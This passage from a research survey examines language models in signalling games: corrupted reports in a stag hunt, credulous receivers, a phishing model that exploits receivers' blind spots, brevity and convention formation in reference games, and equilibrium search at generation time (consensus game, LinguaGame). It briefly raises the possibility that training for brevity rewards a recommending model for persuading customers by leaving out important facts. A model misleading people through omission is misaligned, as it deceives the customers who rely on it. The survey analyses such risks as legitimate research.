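The researchers also looked inside Qwen and Falcon for a pattern of activity that distinguishes the friendly statement from the selfish one. When they removed this pattern at one of Qwen's later layers during play, switching rose from 6% to 70%. But they did not remove a random pattern of the same kind for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the message's content.

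### Inverted reports in a stag hunt

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested groups of two, three or five agents in a version of the Stag Hunt. The agents take turns to report a choice of Stag or Hare, with a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. Stag pays 4 if enough agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always pays 2. A program secretly selects some agents and inverts their choices. If a selected agent chooses Stag, the others see Hare, with a new reason that the same model writes to match.

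The program also carries out the inverted choice, so the public report misstates what the agent wanted to do but correctly states the action that determines the payoffs. An agent that discounted the report would therefore be wrong about the payoffs. The experiment shows how models respond to corrupted reports, but it can't establish whether they learn to discount false ones.

In groups of five that needed three Stags, the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent and in 78% with four. Actual success fell from 97% to 12%. Most of this drop follows directly from inverting the corrupted agents' choices, since with four corrupted agents, a group in which everyone chooses Stag ends up with one Stag and four Hares.

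A history in which everybody had reported Stag was associated with a probability of choosing Stag 50 percentage points higher than one in which nobody had. This is a correlation, and other parts of the shared history could have influenced both the reports and the choices.

The researchers tested how well three simple rules matched the agents' choices. The simplest takes the share of Stag reports so far in the round as the chance that each other player will report Stag, then selects whichever action pays more on average. In the five-player game just described, Stag pays more when that chance is above about 39%, so the rule selects Hare after one Stag in three reports and Stag after two in three. Across all settings, it matched 82.9% of the agents' choices. A rule that also used earlier rounds matched 84.6%, and one that gave more weight to speakers with better records matched 85.0%.

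The last improvement is too small to suggest that the agents learned whom to trust. A speaker's "record" in this rule counts how often the speaker's report matched the group's outcome, which is a poor measure of honesty. An agent that truthfully reports Hare loses credit whenever the group succeeds. The agents also had little time to learn, since no game lasted more than four rounds.

Uncorrupted agents in the five-player game earned an average of 1.44 per turn when the other four were corrupted, although choosing Hare would have guaranteed them 2. They chose Stag too often to maximize their own payoff, but this may not be a failure to use the reports, because the prompt told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium. Falsifying the report without changing the real action would test trust better, and Liu and colleagues propose this condition for future work.

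### What does credulity cost?

How much a credulous receiver loses depends on how the sender misleads it. Suppose the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game adds its bias $b$ to the state once, as most models did in the cheap-talk benchmark. A receiver that acts on the number it sees will always choose an action that is $b$ too high. With a bias of 0.12, its loss is $0.12^2=0.0144$, while a calibrated receiver would subtract the bias and lose nothing.

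Yet the credulous receiver does better than a receiver in the most informative equilibrium, which loses 0.0352, or one that ignores the sender, which loses 0.0833. The same holds at any bias small enough to allow an informative equilibrium. With $N$ intervals, the receiver's equilibrium loss is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3},$$

and the second term alone is at least $b^2$ when there are two or more intervals. Credulity therefore costs little when the two players' interests are close.

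The loss is larger when a sender always makes the same claim. Suppose 30% of products are good and the seller calls all of them good. A buyer who believes the seller accepts every product and is right 30% of the time, while a buyer who ignores the seller declines every product and is right 70% of the time.

Distrust can also lead to mistakes. If the seller is honest, a buyer who ignores the messages is still right only 70% of the time, while one who believes them is always right. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* cites experiments in which people gave messages too little weight. The study prompted its agents to interpret their partners' statements cautiously. Such a warning could protect a receiver from a biased sender but also make it ignore an honest one. The study measured only stability, so it does not show whether the warning had either effect.

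None of the three experiments measures the loss from credulity in language models. The minimal test described earlier would measure it if a language model played the naive receiver.

### Receivers with blind spots

A receiver may also fail to notice the part of a message that would reveal a deception. *Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (2017) models phishing with types of receiver that differ in their ability to detect a deceptive sender. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adds language models to the theory of targeted phishing, using a game in which one agent moves first and the other responds.

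In *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design*, Zhu (2026) models a signalling game in which the receiver may miss some linguistic features of a message. The sender chooses an instruction or other control over the message's meaning, and a language model then generates the text with some randomness. The receiver scores the text on the features it notices, which depend on its type, which Zhu calls its awareness. It then compares how likely that score would be from an honest sender and from a deceptive one.

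For example, suppose honest and deceptive emails sound equally urgent, but the deceptive ones ask for a password in an unusual way. A receiver that scores emails only on urgency gives both kinds the same distribution of scores and can do no better than guessing. A second receiver also uses the request, which moves the average score of deceptive emails two standard deviations away from that of honest ones. If the scores follow bell curves and both kinds of email are equally common, this receiver can set its cut-off halfway between the averages and misjudge only about 16% of emails. Both receivers read the same emails, so the difference in performance comes entirely from the receivers.

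Zhu uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium to work out how senders would exploit these differences, and considers ways to prevent it. A designer can train receivers to notice more features, penalise deceptive instructions or change the mix of receivers. The aim is benign pooling, in which senders who might have deceived choose the same harmless style as everyone else. The receiver then can't use the style to learn about the sender, but the message does less harm.

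The game is a theory of how language-model receivers might behave, not evidence of how they do. The abstract reports numerical experiments that check the bell-curve approximation and show how greater awareness and penalties reduce successful phishing, but it doesn't mention testing any language model. An experimenter could test the central assumption by changing one feature of a message at a time and recording which changes alter a model's decision.

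## Do repeated games make messages shorter without losing information?

One of the four sellers described earlier was honest but used forty words where one would do. Researchers study this kind of waste with reference games, in which a sender and a receiver see the same set of objects but only the sender knows which one is the target. The sender describes the target, and the receiver picks an object. The state is the target's identity, and both players want the receiver to find the target, so their interests agree, as in the Lewis game.

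In a repeated reference game, the same objects reappear as targets, and the players usually learn after each pick whether it was right. People tend to shorten their descriptions as the game goes on. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle, and a week later asks for "back meds".

### A price on words

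Suppose both players get 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise. A description of two words and one of two hundred earn the same if they lead to the same pick, so the sender gains nothing by being brief. A sender who doubts that the receiver will understand even has a reason to add detail. The usual objective for training neural networks in signalling games, as Taniguchi and colleagues set it out, has no term for length either. Subtracting a price $c$ for each token changes this:

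$$u=\mathbf{1}[a=s]-c\,|m|.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a=s]$ is 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 if not, and $|m|$ is the number of tokens in the message.

Suppose the sender earns 1 point for each success and loses 0.01 points per token. A 12-token description that succeeds 95% of the time earns $0.95-0.12=0.83$ points on average, while a 3-token description that succeeds 90% of the time earns $0.90-0.03=0.87$. The shorter one is better because it saves 0.09 points in tokens and loses only 0.05 in accuracy. The two would be equally good if the shorter one succeeded 86% of the time, and below that the longer one would be better.

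Repetition makes short descriptions more accurate. "The dancer" might lead a stranger to the right figure 60% of the time, but a partner who has learned which figure the sender means may get it right 95% of the time. A sender who faces the same penalty for length in every round would therefore start with long descriptions and move to short ones.

If the penalty per token is too high, the sender does best by sending no message. With four objects, a receiver that gets no message guesses correctly a quarter of the time. At a penalty of 0.25 per token, the 3-token description with 90% accuracy has an average payoff of 0.15, while silence has an average payoff of 0.25.

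### What models do without being told

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of GPT-5 agents. The partners took turns describing ten tangrams, human-like figures made of simple geometric shapes, and each figure was the target once in each of five blocks. Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words in the first block to 6 in the last, while their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. GPT-5 pairs barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56, while their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%.

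Accuracy gives a minimum for the information that the messages carry. With $N$ equally likely targets and an error rate $e$, Fano's inequality says that

$$I\;\ge\;\log_2N-H(e)-e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. By this measure, the human pairs went from at least 2.0 bits per description to at least 2.7, in less than a third of the words. The GPT-5 pairs went from at least 0.9 bits to at least 3.2. Their messages became far more informative to the partner but hardly any shorter. Jones and colleagues suggest that models lack a reason to be concise, whereas speaking and listening cost people effort.

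Older models did no better. Hua and Artzi had five models describe photographs to a GPT-4 listener. Each game used four similar photographs, and the model described each one six times. Given only the rules, none of the models shortened its messages. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages as the game went on, and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

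### What models do when told

The researchers then gave more explicit instructions. When asked to give no more information than the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, though GPT-4 still did so far less than people do. When told to condense their messages in every trial, Gemini shortened its messages too, but all three models kept changing their wording, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They both shortened their messages and settled on fixed expressions only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages. IDEFICS and LLaVA did not follow the instruction to condense.

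Much newer models still need explicit instructions to shorten their messages. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 agents match pictures of twelve baskets over five rounds. They compared a prompt to be informative but concise with a prompt to track earlier descriptions and keep shortening them.

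Under the milder prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and these totals fell only modestly over the game. The explicit prompt cut them by 63% and 76% respectively. GPT-5.5 pairs went from using 59 words to refer to all twelve baskets in the first round to 33 in the last, fewer than three per basket, and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2 pairs ended at 92.5%, which Zeng and colleagues read as a possible trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Some short labels failed because they fitted more than one object, as "dark round basket" can.

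The two prompts also differed in output format and interaction rules, so the order to shorten may not explain the whole difference. Still, a general request for concision did not lead the model to describe a basket in three words, although it could do so when told to shorten its messages.

This experiment also helps explain a conflict between earlier results. GPT-5 pairs improved greatly in the tangram game, but *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5.2 agents lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy per round in a four-round basket game, with no significant change in the number of words. Human pairs gained 4.0 points and used 75 fewer words with each round. The four-round game did not show the models pictures from earlier rounds, so they had the old descriptions without the baskets these referred to. When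 the five-round experiment included the earlier pictures, accuracy was high under both prompts. The missing pictures may therefore have caused the decline, although the researchers also made corrections to the program between the two experiments.

### Word frequencies in model dialogue

Statistical laws of language offer another way to look for efficiency. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, applied two of them to 5,760 dialogues between eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is the word's rank from most to least common. With $\alpha=1$, the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and with $\alpha=2$, a quarter as often. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of $n$ words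 grows in proportion to $n^{\beta}$.

Each dialogue started from a one-sentence prompt that described a joint puzzle, a competitive negotiation or a casual conversation. The average $\alpha$ was 2.03 for the cooperative prompt, 1.97 for the competitive one and 1.90 for the casual one, so cooperating models relied somewhat more on a few common words.

Pandey and colleagues also conclude that vocabulary grew faster under cooperation, but their averages give little support for this. The average $\beta$ was 0.604 for cooperation, 0.600 for competition and 0.637 for casual talk. The difference between cooperation and competition is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.10, and casual talk had the highest value. Cooperative dialogues also had the fewest different words, averaging 1,059, compared with 1,163 for competition and 1,699 for casual talk.

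Zipf also observed that common words tend to be short, but neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ depends on word length, so they can't show whether frequent expressions became shorter. The dialogues also had no hidden target, so nobody could have checked whether any shortened expressions still gave the receiver the information.

### Training models to be brief

Researchers have trained models to shorten their messages, either by showing them examples of people doing it or by rewarding short messages that work.

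Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples from television scripts, where a character often introduces something with a full phrase and later refers to it with a shorter one. They trained the models to prefer the full phrase at the first mention, when a listener can't yet understand an abbreviation, and the shorter phrase at the later mention.

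The test game contained no television dialogue. The speaker saw the names of four everyday items and had to describe one without using its name, and GPT-4o mini was the listener. Without the extra training, none of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) became more concise, and they often wrote longer messages as the game went on. After training, Gemma's messages shrank from 42.1 characters in the first repetition to 31.0 in the sixth, and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. The listener's accuracy with the trained models rose over the game and ended close to its accuracy with the untrained versions.

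Human speakers' messages reached 17.3 characters in the same game. That figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, perhaps because they thought the rules required it. Those participants wrote longer messages and were less successful, so the gap between the models and an average participant is smaller than the comparison suggests.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) penalises length without using human examples of shortening. A speaker model based on Gemma 3 12B wrote four descriptions of each target, and a listener model guessed the target from each. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over every description that was longer or had failed. The method has no fixed length penalty $c$. Length only decides between successful descriptions, as if $c$ were too small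 for any saving in tokens to justify a wrong guess.

The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only on success.

The speaker trained on success alone made its messages 7% longer over a game, as one would expect when nothing penalizes length. It was also more accurate than the speaker trained with a length penalty, so brevity did reduce accuracy. A third version learned only to prefer shorter messages, whether or not they worked. With GPT-5 mini as the listener, its accuracy fell almost to chance, much as it does when a high length penalty makes silence the best choice.

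Shortening is common among people but far from universal. In the photograph games, 9 of 30 human speakers did not settle on stable expressions either, and in the tangram games, 6 of 12 did not.

Brevity was harmless in these games because both players wanted the receiver to find the target. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model recommending a product might persuade a customer in few words by leaving out something important. Penalizing length would then reward the omission as well as the shorter wording.

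### Codes made of arbitrary symbols

An agent can also be brief by inventing a code. In *From Signals to Structure*, two GPT-5.4 mini agents played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In every round they saw four of the objects, and the sender had to indicate the target with two or three symbols that had no assigned meaning. The number of possible messages ranged from 4 to 125, depending on the alphabet size and message length. A receiver guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

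The experiment compared five kinds of memory. All agents saw the last 20 rounds. Some had nothing else, while others also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, a private list with ten slots, or such a list plus a general note. In the fifth version, a program compiled a table of successful messages that both agents could read.

With 27 possible messages, pairs with the shared table were right in 83% of the last 50 rounds. Pairs with the notebook and pairs with only the recent rounds were each right in about 65%. The two versions with lists, where old and conflicting entries had built up, reached 53% and 46%. The study then tested the notebook and the recent rounds alone with other numbers of messages. The table gives the accuracy in the last 50 rounds for the settings that the study repeated.

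| Possible messages | Runs | With a notebook | Recent rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 3 | 76% | 58% |

Eight messages are just enough for each of the eight objects to have its own message. If the sender uses one message for two objects early on, only one unused message is left to repair the mistake, and the agents rarely managed to agree on it. With 25 messages, they had spares. A notebook helped more as the number of messages grew, because agents without one lose any convention that hasn't appeared in the last 20 rounds. These differences are only rough estimates because there were so few runs.

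The number of symbols in each message was fixed in each game, so the agents could not choose to be brief. The results suggest that longer codes are harder to agree on. Notebook pairs were right 87% of the time with two symbols from an alphabet of five and 65% of the time with three symbols from an alphabet of three, although the number of possible messages was almost the same (25 and 27).

Structured codes, in which each symbol stands for one feature, appeared only occasionally. Such a code would let a receiver understand a message about an object it had never seen. In the clearest case, the sender's notebook assigned A to red, C to blue, D to circle, E to square and B to small. The receiver still kept a list of whole messages and their meanings, and was right 88% of the time. In most pairs, both agents used such lists.

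Most senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects, so some objects shared a message. Only four objects were on view in each round, which often resolved the ambiguity. When two objects share a message and one of them is the target, the other is also on view in three of every seven rounds, and only then does the receiver have to guess. The receivers decoded the messages nearly as well as any fixed rule could, so most of the lost accuracy came from the senders' codes. Some senders with notebooks also reassigned messages that their partners had already learned.

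### Can a person follow the short form?

A short expression that informs the partner may mean little to anyone else. The speaker penalized for length didn't have this problem with its human listeners, who understood it more often as its messages got shorter. But those listeners had seen the earlier, longer descriptions and learned the right answer after every pick, so by the end they had partly adapted to the speaker.

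Pairs made up of GPT-5 and a person had more trouble with the tangram game. They started at 54% accuracy and reached only about 70%, with messages of around 30 words in the last block. Jones and colleagues noticed that people mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described shapes, so they told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions during the game.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents with this prompt were very accurate and as brief as people. Mixed pairs, made up of a person and a GPT-5 agent, also became as brief as human pairs but remained significantly less accurate. The same short style worked better between two copies of the model than between the model and a person. This comparison is imperfect because the games between GPT-5 agents came from the trials the researchers used to develop the prompt.

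Brevity probably wasn't the obstacle, since mixed pairs did slightly better with the short style than with GPT-5's usual long one. The researchers suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently. Accuracy in mixed pairs combines rounds in which a person read GPT-5's description with rounds in which GPT-5 read a person's, so it doesn't show how well people understood GPT-5's descriptions.

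In the four-round basket game, when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, it used 37 fewer words per round to refer to them, and accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy hardly changed. The model's shorter descriptions may have confused people, but it was also working without the earlier pictures and reused fewer of its previous words as the game went on, and either of these could have caused the errors.

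Only models read the three-word basket labels and the codes made of arbitrary symbols. In the games that included people, every human receiver took part from the first round, so the results don't show whether someone who joined later or read only the final messages would understand them.

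## Does solving a signalling game at generation time improve utterances?

Instructions, practice and extra training can all change how a language model describes things. Another approach selects each utterance just before the model sends it, without changing the model's parameters. The model writes several candidates, a procedure estimates how a listener would interpret each one, and the model sends the one whose estimated interpretation best matches the intended meaning. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes recent systems of this kind. They can choose only among the candidates the model has written, and the choice is only as good as the procedure's estimates of the listener's interpretations.

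### Choosing words by how a listener would read them

The idea comes from the rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman proposed in 2012 to explain how people understand more than an utterance literally says. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. A literal listener $L_0$ believes whatever the message $m$ says. A speaker $S_1$ chooses words by predicting how this listener will respond. A pragmatic listener $L_1$ then works out what such a speaker probably meant:

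$$L_0(s\mid m)\propto P(s)\,T(m,s),\quad S_1(m\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha[\log L_0(s\mid m)-C(m)]},\quad L_1(s\mid m)\propto P(s)\,S_1(m\mid s).$$

Here $T(m,s)$ is 1 if the message is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, $C(m)$ is the cost of the message, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker favours better messages.

Suppose both players see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". To refer to the blue circle, the speaker can truthfully say "blue" or "circle". A literal listener would pick the blue circle half the time after hearing "blue" and every time after hearing "circle". If $\alpha=1$ and no word carries a penalty, the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. With $\alpha=4$, the speaker says "circle" 94% of the time.

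"Blue" is true of the blue circle, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 60% and the circle 40%. It would still choose the circle if its prior probability for the circle were more than 1.5 times that for the blue square.

If all states are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's rule is a product of three factors:

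$$S_1(m\mid s)\propto T(m,s)\times n(m)^{-\alpha}\times e^{-\alpha C(m)},$$

where $n(m)$ is the number of states in which the message is true. Scontras and colleagues relate the factors to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, informative and economical. The speaker never sends a false message if a true one is available, however short the false one is. Informativeness and economy, by contrast, can compensate for each other. In the example, an extra cost of 0.69 for "circle" would make the speaker equally likely to say "blue".

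*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) replaces the literal listener with the language model's own guesses, because the model has no table of which words are true of which objects. In the party game Wavelength, a speaker sees a target number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue of a few words. A clue is good if listeners guess close to the target. For a target of 70, one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3.

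In the language-model version, the model proposes clues and estimates what number a listener would infer from each. The rational speech act calculation then gives a higher probability to clues that point to the target. This produced significantly better clues than asking for a clue directly or having the model reason step by step first. But adding the calculation did not significantly improve the models' accuracy when they interpreted clues. The largest models were already close to human accuracy without it.

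The study applied the same penalty to every clue, whatever its length, so its gains are in informativeness and not in brevity. The rule also treats truth as a matter of degree, so it no longer excludes a misleading clue but gives it a low probability if the model predicts that it will mislead.

Selection can help because a model may recognise a good utterance that it would rarely write. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that a model was not generally more likely to handle an item well as a speaker when it had judged that item correctly as a listener. But the imagined listener can differ from the real one. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that researchers have used only simulated listeners to test speaker models that plan around a listener's changing beliefs. Unlike people, these simulated listeners "never wonder whether the speaker has simply overlooked something".

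### The consensus game

In the consensus game of Jacob and colleagues, a generator signals "correct" or "incorrect" to a discriminator through its choice of answer, and both adapt. This differs from the rational speech act model, where the speaker adapts to a fixed literal listener.

The procedure first derives each player's original policy from the language model. For the generator, it compares how likely each answer is after the prompt "Answer:" and after "Incorrect Answer:". For the discriminator, it asks the model whether each answer is correct. Over 5,000 rounds, each player then shifts towards choices that would have scored well against the other's average play so far. Finally, the procedure ranks the answers by the probability that one of the players now gives them. With four candidates, a round took about 40 microseconds, so the search took about 0.2 seconds and needed no further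 calls to the model.

The rule for shifting comes from piKL, an algorithm for board games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted a program that played the strategy game Diplomacy well but still moved as people do. They trained a policy $\pi_0$ to imitate human players and subtracted a penalty for leaving it:

$$U=u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

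The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the policies are the same and grows as they separate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After $t$ rounds, the player updates its policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\left\{\frac{Q_t(a)+\lambda\log\pi_0(a)}{1/(\eta t)+\lambda}\right\},$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average payoff that action $a$ would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. As $t$ grows, $1/(\eta t)$ disappears and the policy approaches

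$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Each action's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its payoff. When the actions are utterances, the original probability serves the same purpose as utterance cost in the rational speech act model, since an unusual utterance needs a higher payoff to become the most likely choice.

In Diplomacy, with $\lambda=0.1$, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than a search without the penalty for departing from human habits.

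Jacob and colleagues tested the consensus game on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school reading comprehension (RACE-High) and a broad knowledge test (MMLU). The "contrast" column uses the generator's policy from before any game.

| Test and model size | Most likely answer | Contrast with "incorrect" prompt | Discriminator alone | Generator after the game |
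|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.1 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.3 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.1 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

On the science and reading questions, most of the improvement came from the contrast between prompts, and the equilibrium search added about two or three points. The abstract's claim that the 7B model outperforms much larger ones also depends less on the game than it may seem. On ARC-Challenge, the contrast alone raised the 7B model to 56.5%, above LLaMA-65B (56.0%) and PaLM-540B (53.0%).

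The game's own contribution is clearer in how it combines the two players. The contrast was more accurate on science questions, while the discriminator was more accurate on MMLU with the 7B model. After the game, accuracy was near or above that of the better one each time, although the procedure had no advance information about which was better. The exception was a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, where the 13B model scored 61.1% after the game and 69.2% with the discriminator alone.

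Gains were small on the two tests where the model had to write its own candidates. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 7B model rose from 33.4% to 34.6%. The 13B model rose from 33.1% to 39.8%, but the discriminator alone reached 39.1%, and the 0.7-point difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On grade-school mathematics, taking the majority answer from 20 attempts did nearly as well as using the game to weight the attempts.

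Misconceptions are a hard case even with the penalty for leaving the original policy. Suppose there are two candidate answers, one true and one false, and both players' original policies favour the true one with the same probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in these tests, the reversed code, which treats the false answer as correct, remains an equilibrium unless that probability is above about 86%. The players normally avoid the reversed code because they start from the original policies and move towards whichever code those favour. If the original policies favour a misconception, the same process makes the model more confident in the false answer.

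Later work continues to look for equilibria during generation. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) also treats generation as a signalling game and adds constraints, because players can settle on a poor equilibrium when a game has several. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) replaces individual tokens until the text reaches an equilibrium, and tests the method on question answering. Its convergence proof requires the model's probabilities for different positions to fit one joint distribution, which training does not guarantee.

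### LinguaGame

The consensus game chooses among answers to a question. LinguaGame, which Ye and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a similar search to choose each utterance in simulated Chinese civil cases and debates. The hidden state is the speaker's intent and its strategy for pursuing it.

Before an agent speaks, the procedure goes through these steps:

1. The agent selects an intent from a fixed list and, where the intent has any, a strategy. Courtroom agents have nine intents and twelve strategies, which the researchers drew up with practising judges and lawyers.
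2. The agent writes three candidate utterances that express this choice. The model's probabilities for the three texts give the sender's original policy.
3. The agent due to reply acts as the receiver. It infers the intent and the strategy behind each candidate, and its probabilities give the receiver's original policy.
4. An algorithm outside the model updates both policies for 5,000 rounds.
5. The candidate with the highest final probability joins the dialogue. The procedure discards the other candidates, the intent and the strategy.

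Sender and receiver share a payoff for successful recovery. Writing $i$ for the intent, $k$ for the strategy, $\sigma$ for the sender's policy and $\rho$ for the receiver's, it is

$$U=\sum_{i,k}p(i,k)\sum_m\sigma(m\mid i,k)\big[w\,\rho(i\mid m)+(1-w)\,\rho(k\mid m)\big].$$

The prior $p(i,k)$ is the probability the model assigns to each intent and strategy given the context. The weight $w$ is 0.5, or 1 for intents that have no strategies. Each player also incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the divergence from its original policy, with $\lambda=0.1$.

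The receiver in this game can recover the strategy more easily than an ordinary listener could, because it chooses only from strategies that belong to the true intent, which in effect reveals the intent. When a lawyer submits a claim, for example, the receiver has only two strategies to choose from.

Ye and colleagues say that they use piKL, but their printed rule divides by $\eta+\lambda/t$ instead of the original $1/(\eta t)+\lambda$. They set both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the two denominators nearly agree by the last round, at 0.100 for the printed rule and 0.102 for the original. In the first round, they are 0.2 and 10.1, so the printed rule makes much larger early changes. The difference could be a misprint or a feature of the program. It would matter more with other settings, since the printed denominator approaches the learning rate $\eta$ instead of the penalty weight $\lambda$.

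### Three candidates in court

In an example from the LinguaGame study, a defence lawyer wants to challenge the legality of some medical receipts. The lawyer can raise no objection, say that the receipts are not legally valid, or suggest that somebody stole them. These candidates have original probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so without the game the lawyer would most likely suggest theft.

Suppose the receiver stays fixed and recovers the intended meaning from these candidates at rates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying each original probability by $e^{Q/\lambda}$ gives the sender's final policy.

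| Candidate | Original probability | Recovery rate | Final probability, $\lambda=0.1$ | Final probability, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 12% |
| Not legally valid | 0.3 | 0.9 | 97% | 41% |
| Obtained by stealing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 46% |

The clearest candidate wins easily at the penalty weight used in the study, but the original favourite leads at a weight of 1. The two change places at about 0.78. With its learning rate left at 0.1, the printed rule would instead give 75% to the suggestion of stealing at a penalty weight of 1. This would exaggerate the original preference, whereas a penalty for departing from that preference should only preserve it.

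In LinguaGame itself, the receiver does not stay fixed. It shifts towards interpretations that would be right given how the sender uses the candidates, and it shifts further if the context makes the intent likely. Suppose the original receiver would recover an intent from some utterance only 10% of the time. If that intent has a prior probability of 0.9 and the sender always uses the utterance for it, the updated receiver could recover it about 91% of the time. (This takes $w=0.5$ and assumes that the other readings gain nothing.)

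That updated receiver exists only inside the search, and the agent that replies next is the same language model as before. The search can therefore select an utterance because the simulated receiver has adapted to it, even if the actual listener would not understand it any better. The rational speech act speaker avoids this problem because its literal listener never changes.

The original probabilities may also limit the game's effect. The procedure adds up the log-probabilities of an utterance's tokens, so each extra token usually lowers the score. At a penalty weight of 0.1, perfect recovery can raise a candidate's odds against one that is never understood by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If each token has a probability of 0.6, 20 extra tokens reduce the original odds by a factor of about 27,000. A clear candidate can therefore score lower than a shorter one that is never understood,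 unless the program corrects for length, which the published procedure doesn't mention.

### Did the dialogues improve?

Ye and colleagues compared three systems, all running on the model Qwen2.5-32B. In the plain system, agents had only their roles and the rules of the setting. The second added the prompts to choose an intent and a strategy, and the full system also added the game. Each system produced 100 dialogues from the same 50 court cases and 50 debate topics.

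Eight graduate students rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. The four linguistics students rated clarity and conciseness. The four law students rated argument (whether the utterances were well grounded and logical) and tactic (how well speakers adapted to what others had said).

| | Plain system | Intent prompts | Intent prompts and game |
|---|---|---|---|
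| Utterances per dialogue | 114 | 79 | 81 |
| Tokens per utterance | 108 | 93 | 98 |
| Clarity | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Conciseness | 3.59 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Argument | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Tactic | 3.34 | 3.39 | 4.01 |

The full system had the highest ratings in both courts and debates, and agreement among the raters was substantial. The study claims that the full system is also more concise, since it used fewer and shorter utterances than the plain one. But the reduction came from the intent prompts. Adding the game made utterances about 5% longer on average and slightly more numerous. In court, the average dialogue fell from roughly 14,400 tokens to 8,100 with the intent prompts, then rose to 8,800 with the game.

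Conciseness ratings nevertheless rose more with the game (by 0.45) than with the prompts (by 0.12). The two findings can both be right, because the raters judged whether a dialogue avoided repetition and digression, not how many words it used. A longer dialogue with more relevant content may seem more concise. The ratings are evidence that readers found less padding, but not that the agents conveyed the same information in fewer words.

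The game's winner differed from the original policy's top candidate for 1,366 of 8,139 utterances (16.8%). The students judged 1,000 of these changes by picking which of the three candidates best followed the preceding utterance.

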